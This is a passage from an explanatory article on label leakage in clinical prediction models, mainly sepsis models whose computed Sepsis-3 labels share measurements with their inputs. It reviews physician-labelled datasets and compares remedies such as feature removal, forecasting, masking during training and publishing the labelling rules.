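In all three, none of which is a case of defining features, the researchers knew about the mismatch but continued because better labels would have taken too much time or money. They justified this with other goals that the data could support, such as saving staff time or testing whether a new data source improved predictions. The same reasons apply to sepsis, where running a consensus definition over the records is far cheaper than asking doctors to judge every patient. Kernahan and colleagues also found that the papers' summaries obscured the mismatch, so readers had to study the full text to notice it.

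Both studies are small, and Guerdan and colleagues recruited their interviewees through their own professional networks. The studies are useful for understanding motives but cannot show how often teams give a model the measurements that define its label.

### What can be counted so far

The available figures cannot be combined into an overall rate. In sepsis prediction for intensive care, nearly all labels are computed, and many of the models received at least some of the measurements used in the labeling rule. For chronic kidney disease, most of the reviewed models received diagnostic measurements, but the number with computed labels is unknown. Patent search has one published example, and most other fields have no count.

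The reliable way to fill these gaps is to compare each paper's labelling rule with its list of inputs, but published papers often don't contain enough detail for this. Of the 21 sepsis studies whose quality the 2021 overview assessed, only two had released the code or data needed to reproduce their labels. Looking for suspiciously high scores doesn't work. The winner of the PhysioNet challenge had bilirubin, creatinine and platelets among its inputs and scored 0.360 out of 1, while models of the Indian kidney dataset exceed 95% accuracy even without the diagnostic measurements.

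## What can data curators and model builders do about it?

Hagmann and colleagues suggest either keeping the labelling process separate from the inputs or forecasting the measurements and applying the definition to the forecasts. To separate labels from inputs, a team can get the labels from another source or remove the defining features. It can also hide the defining measurements in part of the training data, or apply the definition directly, without a model. Independent labels have the most evidence so far but also cost the most.

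### Asking doctors for the label

In 2016 the surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim began collecting sepsis labels from its senior physicians. Every day from 14:00, the physician on duty fills in a questionnaire on a tablet for each patient. The main question is the working diagnosis: septic shock, severe sepsis, sepsis, SIRS, or neither SIRS nor sepsis. The physician also records where the infection is, which organs are failing and why, and whether the patient has got better or worse.

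Schamoni and colleagues checked how much the answers depend on who gives them. On six days a second physician also rated the patients, 127 in all, with three physicians taking part. On whether a patient had sepsis, their agreement was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The physicians agreed much less with the Sepsis-3 labels that a program computed for the same days. That agreement was 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale:

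κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the physicians and the program each call half of the days "sepsis", they would agree on 50% of days by chance. A kappa of 0.34 then means they agree on 67% of days, and an alpha of 0.94 means two physicians agree on about 97%.

The researchers trained models on 620 patients, 200 of whom developed sepsis on their second day in the unit or later. The best model had an AUROC of 0.817 for the period from 12 to 8 hours before onset and 0.837 at 4 hours, but only 0.670 at 24 hours. These are averages over ten test sets with 20 septic patients each, so small differences mean little.

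The main advantage of this remedy is that the SOFA measurements, including bilirubin, stayed among the inputs. A linear version of the model shows how it used them. C-reactive protein had the largest weight (0.60 per standard deviation) and platelets the second largest (0.47), while bilirubin and urine output each had a weight of −0.02. A linear model that had learned to imitate the SOFA score would need substantial weights on both bilirubin and urine output.

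Higher platelet counts raised the predicted risk and higher creatinine lowered it (−0.18), the opposite of how SOFA scores them. Schamoni and colleagues present both weights as potentially surprising discoveries, but there are more ordinary explanations.

The inputs also include blood urea nitrogen, with a weight of 0.22, and its ratio to creatinine, with a weight of 0.27. Failing kidneys usually raise both urea and creatinine. If both are one standard deviation higher and their ratio is unchanged, the score goes up by 0.22 − 0.18 = 0.04. The model therefore doesn't treat kidney failure as protective, even though the negative creatinine weight alone suggests it does.

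Time in the unit could explain some of the platelet result. Septic patients had spent a median of 5.8 days there before their first episode, while the other patients stayed a median of 2 days. Platelet counts often rise in the second week after major surgery, so a high count may partly reflect a longer stay.

A later Mannheim model avoids this problem by comparing each septic patient with ten others who had been in the unit equally long. Holke, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical expert-assigned ground truth for sepsis diagnosis in the Intensive Care Unit*, used questionnaire labels for 1,418 patients, of whom 390 developed sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 70% (the share of patients without sepsis whom it classified correctly). Five of its 15 predictors were statistically significant, and neither platelets nor creatinine was among them.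 The team had not yet tested the model at another hospital.

### Where the doctors and the definition disagree

Lindner and colleagues analysed 7,291 questionnaires and 761 complete stays from the survey's first year. They ran the Sepsis-3 rule on the same patients and treated the physicians' labels as the reference.

| Task for the Sepsis-3 rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify stays with sepsis at any time | 67% | 94% |
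| Identify the onset in time | about 55% | about 83% |

The rule and the physicians mostly agree on which patients get sepsis, but they agree much less on when it starts. This helps to explain the kappa of 0.34, which compares individual days. The alpha for whole stays was between 0.63 and 0.65.

For patients who developed sepsis in the unit, who would benefit most from an early warning, the sensitivity for onset was only 29% to 38%, depending on the version of the criteria. However, the scoring was strict. The rule had to fire within the 24 hours before the first sepsis label, so firing one hour after the label counted as a miss. If a physician recognised sepsis at 14:00, filled in the questionnaire and then ordered the antibiotic, that sequence could have made the rule fire too late.

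Almost everyone in the unit met the organ-failure criterion. Even among the questionnaires that recorded no sepsis, 89.5% had a SOFA total of 2 or more. The orders for cultures and antibiotics decided the result whether the definition used SOFA or the older SIRS criteria, so both versions selected nearly the same stays.

In 153 questionnaires, the physician suspected an infection and the patient had a SOFA total of at least 2, but the physician recorded no sepsis. Lindner and colleagues think the physicians may have attributed the organ failure to something else. The rule cannot make that distinction because it only checks whether infection and organ failure occur together.

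The death rates partly support the physicians' labels. Of the patients ever labelled with sepsis, 31% died in the unit, compared with 10% of the rest. But patients whose worst label was SIRS died more often (19.5%) than those whose worst label was sepsis or severe sepsis (5.9% each). The difference came from neurosurgical patients, in whom a brain haemorrhage can cause SIRS without infection. A model trained to treat the five categories as steps of increasing severity would therefore learn a false order.

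### How far to trust the doctors' labels

The agreement of 0.94 probably overstates how reliable the labels are for early warning. The three physicians worked in the same unit and discussed patients at handovers. A patient's label also stayed the same from one day to the next 83% of the time, and it is easy to agree about someone who has been in septic shock for a week. The first day of sepsis is harder to judge, and the study doesn't report agreement for that day separately.

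Doctors from different hospitals seem to agree less. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent five written cases to a sample of intensive-care physicians and reached the conclusion in the title. A written case leaves out the bedside examination, so the survey may understate how well doctors agree in practice. Still, a model trained in Mannheim may learn what the senior physicians of one unit call sepsis.

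The labels aren't fully independent of the definitions either. The questionnaire's answer options come from the older definition, and Sepsis-3 appeared a few months before the survey began. The physicians also saw the same bilirubin and creatinine values that the model receives. According to the 2019 paper, they were told to use their own judgement rather than follow the guidelines strictly, but according to the 2022 paper, they were given no instructions.

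Agreement on the questionnaire item "suspected infection" was only slight, possibly because of its wording. Physicians ticked this item for only 5.7% of the patients they recorded as being in septic shock, but marked a site of infection for 97% of them. Some physicians evidently took "suspected" to mean "not yet confirmed". Lindner and colleagues instead conclude that suspicion of infection is an unclear clinical concept.

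Asking physicians about sepsis also changes the care they give. Five of the six physicians the researchers interviewed said that the survey had influenced how they assessed patients and what treatment they chose. They considered this an improvement, but the labels therefore come from a unit where someone asks about sepsis every day.

The survey has to continue, too. In Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Früherkennung der Sepsis durch Maschinelles Lernen*, a 2023 press release from the Mannheim medical faculty, two of the researchers say that developers must keep updating the labels until a reliable test for sepsis exists. Other teams cannot download the labels, because patient privacy prevents the hospital from publishing them.

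### Committees, outcomes and billing codes

A hospital without a daily survey can ask experts to review old records. Niemantsverdriet, de Hond and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning approach using endpoint adjudication committee labels*, did this for 375 emergency visits in Utrecht. Two members of an 18-person committee read each record, including what happened after the visit, and a third joined them if they disagreed. The committee made at least 750 reviews and identified 75 cases of sepsis.

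Small datasets limit which models a team can train. A logistic regression with 70 inputs had an AUROC of 0.99 on the Utrecht training data but 0.73 on test data. With nine inputs, mainly vital signs, the test AUROC was 0.84. A lasso model, which can drop inputs, reached 0.85 starting from all 70.

The committee had instructions to apply Sepsis-3, so its labels depend more on that definition than the Mannheim labels do. Niemantsverdriet and colleagues suggest that this may be why the vital signs predicted so well. A team that wants labels independent of the definition needs to tell its experts what to judge instead, for example whether an infection is causing the patient's organ failure.

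Another option is to predict something that the hospital observes. Gomes, Dhanoa and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting sepsis treatment decisions in the paediatric emergency department using machine learning*, set out to predict the treatments and outcomes of children with suspected sepsis. These labels don't require a consensus definition of sepsis, but they change what the model predicts. A model that predicts treatment learns what doctors do, including their mistakes. Death is a less ambiguous label, but a patient who survives because of treatment counts as a negative example, however ill she was.

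Billing codes are the cheapest labels that people assign, but de Hond, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues (2022) argue against using them to train sepsis models in *Sepsis labels defined by claims-based methods are ill-suited for training machine learning*.

### Removing the defining features

If independent labels are too expensive, a team can keep the computed label and delete the inputs that define it. In a well-known example from outside medicine, Alec Go, Richa Bhayani and Lei Huang trained programs in 2009 to tell positive tweets from negative ones. They collected 1.6 million tweets that contained emoticons and labelled each one positive if the emoticon was a smile and negative if it was a frown. They then deleted the emoticons so that the programs had to learn from the words.

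They tested the programs on 359 tweets that people had labelled by hand, some of which had never contained an emoticon. Accuracy was above 80%. The hand-labelled test set matters as much as deleting the emoticons, because it measures whether the programs can recognise sentiment and not just predict a missing emoticon.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea in *CardioMeta* to diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, though without independent test labels. In their data, from the American health survey NHANES, participants count as diabetic if they report a diagnosis, take diabetes medication, or have a blood sugar measurement above a threshold. CardioMeta is a neural network that predicts all three diseases. For the main result, the researchers removed each disease's defining variables from the inputs for that disease, restoring them only for comparison.

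| Model and measure | Without defining variables | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CardioMeta, AUROC | 0.839 | 0.899 |
| LightGBM (decision trees), AUROC | 0.832 | 0.902 |
| CardioMeta, area under the precision-recall curve | 0.536 | 0.676 |

All figures are averages over the three diseases. Reporting both columns is good practice because it lets readers see how much of a score depends on the overlap between label and inputs.

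The values in the right-hand column are surprisingly low, though. The cardiovascular disease label is based entirely on participants' own reports of conditions such as a heart attack or stroke. According to the paper, the comparison restores these reports to the inputs. A decision tree should then predict the label perfectly, and the other two diseases would need to average only about 0.85 to give an overall AUROC of 0.90. They already reach that average without their defining variables. Either blood pressure and blood sugar barely improved the predictions, which is hard to believe, or the comparison left out part of the defining information. The gap of 0.06 may therefore understate the effect.

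CardioMeta processes the inputs in a shared part of the network, then passes the result to a separate output for each disease. Blood sugar is a defining feature for diabetes but an ordinary input for high blood pressure. If it enters the shared part to help predict high blood pressure, the diabetes output can use it too, and the paper doesn't explain how the network prevents this. Any leak must be small, because LightGBM and similar models score almost the same without the defining variables, but a team that copies the design should remove those variables before the shared part.

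### What removal leaves behind

Deleting a column does not always delete the information in it. The Mannheim table is a good example, because Schamoni and colleagues added several calculated inputs. If someone deletes creatinine, the table still contains blood urea nitrogen and the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine. Dividing one by the other gives creatinine back exactly:

creatinine = urea nitrogen / (urea nitrogen / creatinine)

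If urea nitrogen is 40 mg/dl and its ratio to creatinine is 40, creatinine is 1.0 mg/dl. Similarly, multiplying the lung ratio by the oxygen fraction gives the oxygen pressure in arterial blood. Before training, a curator should therefore trace every calculated column to its sources and then run the detection test on the remaining inputs.

Proxy features are harder to deal with. After Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues removed blood pressure and blood-pressure drugs, their model for predicting high blood pressure still relied most on vital signs, medication and medical history, and demographic data. The paper reports these as groups, so a reader cannot tell whether the model used heart rate, which is harmless, or another drug that doctors prescribe to people with high blood pressure.

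Correlation with the defining feature is a poor reason to delete a proxy. Liver enzymes correlate with bilirubin because both reflect the state of the liver, and curators remove bilirubin so that the model will learn from inputs like these enzymes. A better test is whether the input will be available when the model is used. A drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis won't help find undiagnosed patients, however well it predicts the label in old records.

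Removal also wastes information. In the liver experiment, the network without bilirubin was no more accurate than a constant answer. Removing everything SOFA uses would take away blood pressure, oxygen levels, platelets, creatinine and the coma score, and few doctors would trust a sepsis alarm that ignored all of these. Removal loses much less in patent search, because a new application has no examiner citations anyway.

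### Forecasting the measurements

A team can keep all the measurements and change what the model predicts. *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare* (2024) proposes a model that forecasts the clinical variables themselves. A program then applies the consensus definition to the forecasts. The "causes" in the title are the variables that determine the label. Bilirubin, for example, determines the liver grade but doesn't cause sepsis.

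Forecasting the measurements lets a doctor see why the program predicts sepsis, for example because it forecasts a bilirubin of 2.4 mg/dl tomorrow. The forecasts also work with any definition that uses the same variables, so a hospital could adopt the new bilirubin thresholds of SOFA-2 without training a new model.

The target is now a future measurement, which no rule computes from the present inputs. This holds only if the target is a real reading, not an old value carried forward. Developers should therefore train and test such a model only on time points with a new laboratory result.

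Applying thresholds to a forecast also takes care, because models that minimise squared error predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a patient's bilirubin tomorrow has a 60% chance of being 1.5 and a 40% chance of being 2.5. The average is 1.9, which gives a liver grade of 1, so the program would miss the 40% chance of grade 2.

The problem gets worse with SOFA because each grade depends on the worst value in 24 hours. A mean arterial pressure below 70 mm Hg scores one point. Suppose a patient averages 80, but each hourly reading has a 5% chance of falling below 70. If the readings were independent, the chance of at least one low reading in a day would be 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%. Real readings aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a program that forecasts a steady 80 would give the patient no point.

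To avoid this, the model can simulate many possible futures for each patient, and the program can apply the definition to each future. If 300 of 1,000 simulated futures meet the definition, the predicted risk is 30%.

Forecasting leaves some problems unsolved. The infection half of Sepsis-3 depends on doctors' orders, so the model would have to predict what doctors will do. A forecaster that always received bilirubin during training may also rely on its current value as heavily as a classifier would, and fail in the same way when that value is missing.

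### Hiding measurements during training

A more direct way to prepare a model for missing measurements is to hide them in some of the training examples. The label still comes from the complete record. In a random share p of the examples, the program blanks bilirubin and sets an extra column to "bilirubin missing". The model then minimises

average loss = (1 − p) × loss with bilirubin + p × loss without bilirubin

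The extra column shows whether bilirubin is present or hidden. When it is present, the labelling rule still gives the best prediction, but when it is hidden, the model can't apply the rule and has to learn from the other inputs. With p = 0.2, the Mannheim training set would supply about 64,700 examples with bilirubin hidden.

This differs from ordinary dropout, which switches off random units inside a network during training. Schamoni and colleagues used dropout in their network's hidden layers, but that leaves the input columns intact.

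When the program hides a measurement, it must also hide everything else that reveals the same value. If it blanks the latest bilirubin result but leaves the daily maximum or the liver grade, the model will use those. The program should usually hide measurements from the same blood sample together, because in practice they are missing together. If the model reads a patient's history, the program must also hide the earlier results, or the model can use the value from half an hour before.

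The Heidelberg group did not test this method, but its experiments suggest how well it would work. When the defining features are missing, a model trained this way should do about as well as one trained without them. For patents, that would be an F1 of about 76% instead of 0%. For the liver grade, accuracy would stay at about 76%, the same as giving every patient the same grade, although the ranking of patients might improve.

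Random hiding also trains the model on an unrepresentative group of patients. Every example with hidden bilirubin comes from someone doctors chose to test, and untested patients are usually healthier. If 17% of tested patients with low ALAT have high bilirubin, the figure for untested patients might be 3%, and the model would raise too many alarms. A hospital could correct this by testing a random sample of patients it would not normally test and adjusting the predicted risks to match the results.

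None of this makes the label more valid. The model still predicts Sepsis-3, including its errors, and its score on complete records remains uninformative.

### Running the rule itself

When all the measurements are available, a few lines of code give the exact answer. The rule can also be useful when some are missing, provided that the program doesn't fill the gaps with zeros. Each missing organ grade must lie between 0 and 4, so

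known total ≤ SOFA total ≤ known total + 4 × number of missing grades

If the known grades add up to at least 2, the patient meets the SOFA criterion whatever the missing tests would show. If the invented patient's other five organs had a grade of 0 and nobody had measured her bilirubin, her total would be between 0 and 4. The program could report that the criterion is undecided and that a bilirubin test would settle it. This is more helpful than a confident "no sepsis", and it needs no training data.

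A model is needed only for the undecided patients. A model trained with hidden measurements, as described above, could estimate the chance that their missing grades bring the total to 2.

The rule works less well as an early warning because it can't trigger until the doctors have placed their orders. It misses the onset in nearly half of the cases, judged by the Mannheim physicians' labels.

### Publishing the labelling rule

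Model builders can choose between these remedies only if they know how the curator made the label. The curator can publish the program that computed it with almost no effort. The documentation should also state the version of the definition, the time windows, the assumed baseline and the treatment of missing values, since each can change a patient's label. The most useful addition would be to mark every column that the program read, directly or through a calculated score, so that anyone who downloads the table can see which inputs are defining.

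Existing guidance comes close to recommending this. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, includes a question for curators about whether their data were directly observable, reported by people, or derived from other data. TRIPOD is the main reporting guideline for papers on clinical prediction models. Its 2024 version, TRIPOD+AI, covers machine learning and recommends that researchers define the outcome and all the predictors and explain how and when they measured them. A paper can do all of this without comparing the outcome's definition with the predictors, which leaves readers to notice any overlap. PROBAST includes a question about this overlap, but reviewers usually apply the checklist after publication.

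To close this gap, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues propose that papers on chronic disease report whether diagnostic thresholds, medication or disease history are part of both the label and the input. Authors could do this by adding a column to the table of predictors that most papers already contain.

### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends on what the model is for.

| Purpose | Suitable remedy |
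| --- | --- |
| Find patients who meet the definition now | Run the rule |
| Estimate the result when measurements are missing | Run the rule where it is decisive, and use a model trained with hidden measurements elsewhere |
| Predict who will meet the definition later | Forecast the measurements, and compare the result with a no-change baseline |
| Recognise the disease as doctors do | Collect doctors' labels and keep all the inputs |
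| Discover new risk factors | Use doctors' labels or observed outcomes |
| Find earlier patents for a new application | Remove the citations from the inputs |

A team that can get only a few hundred expert labels should probably use them for testing, as the tweet researchers did. It could train the model on Sepsis-3 labels, with the defining features removed or partly hidden, and then measure how well the model's predictions match the doctors' labels. With 75 septic patients, as in Utrecht, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank two similar models, but precise enough to detect a model that misses half of the patients whom doctors consider septic.
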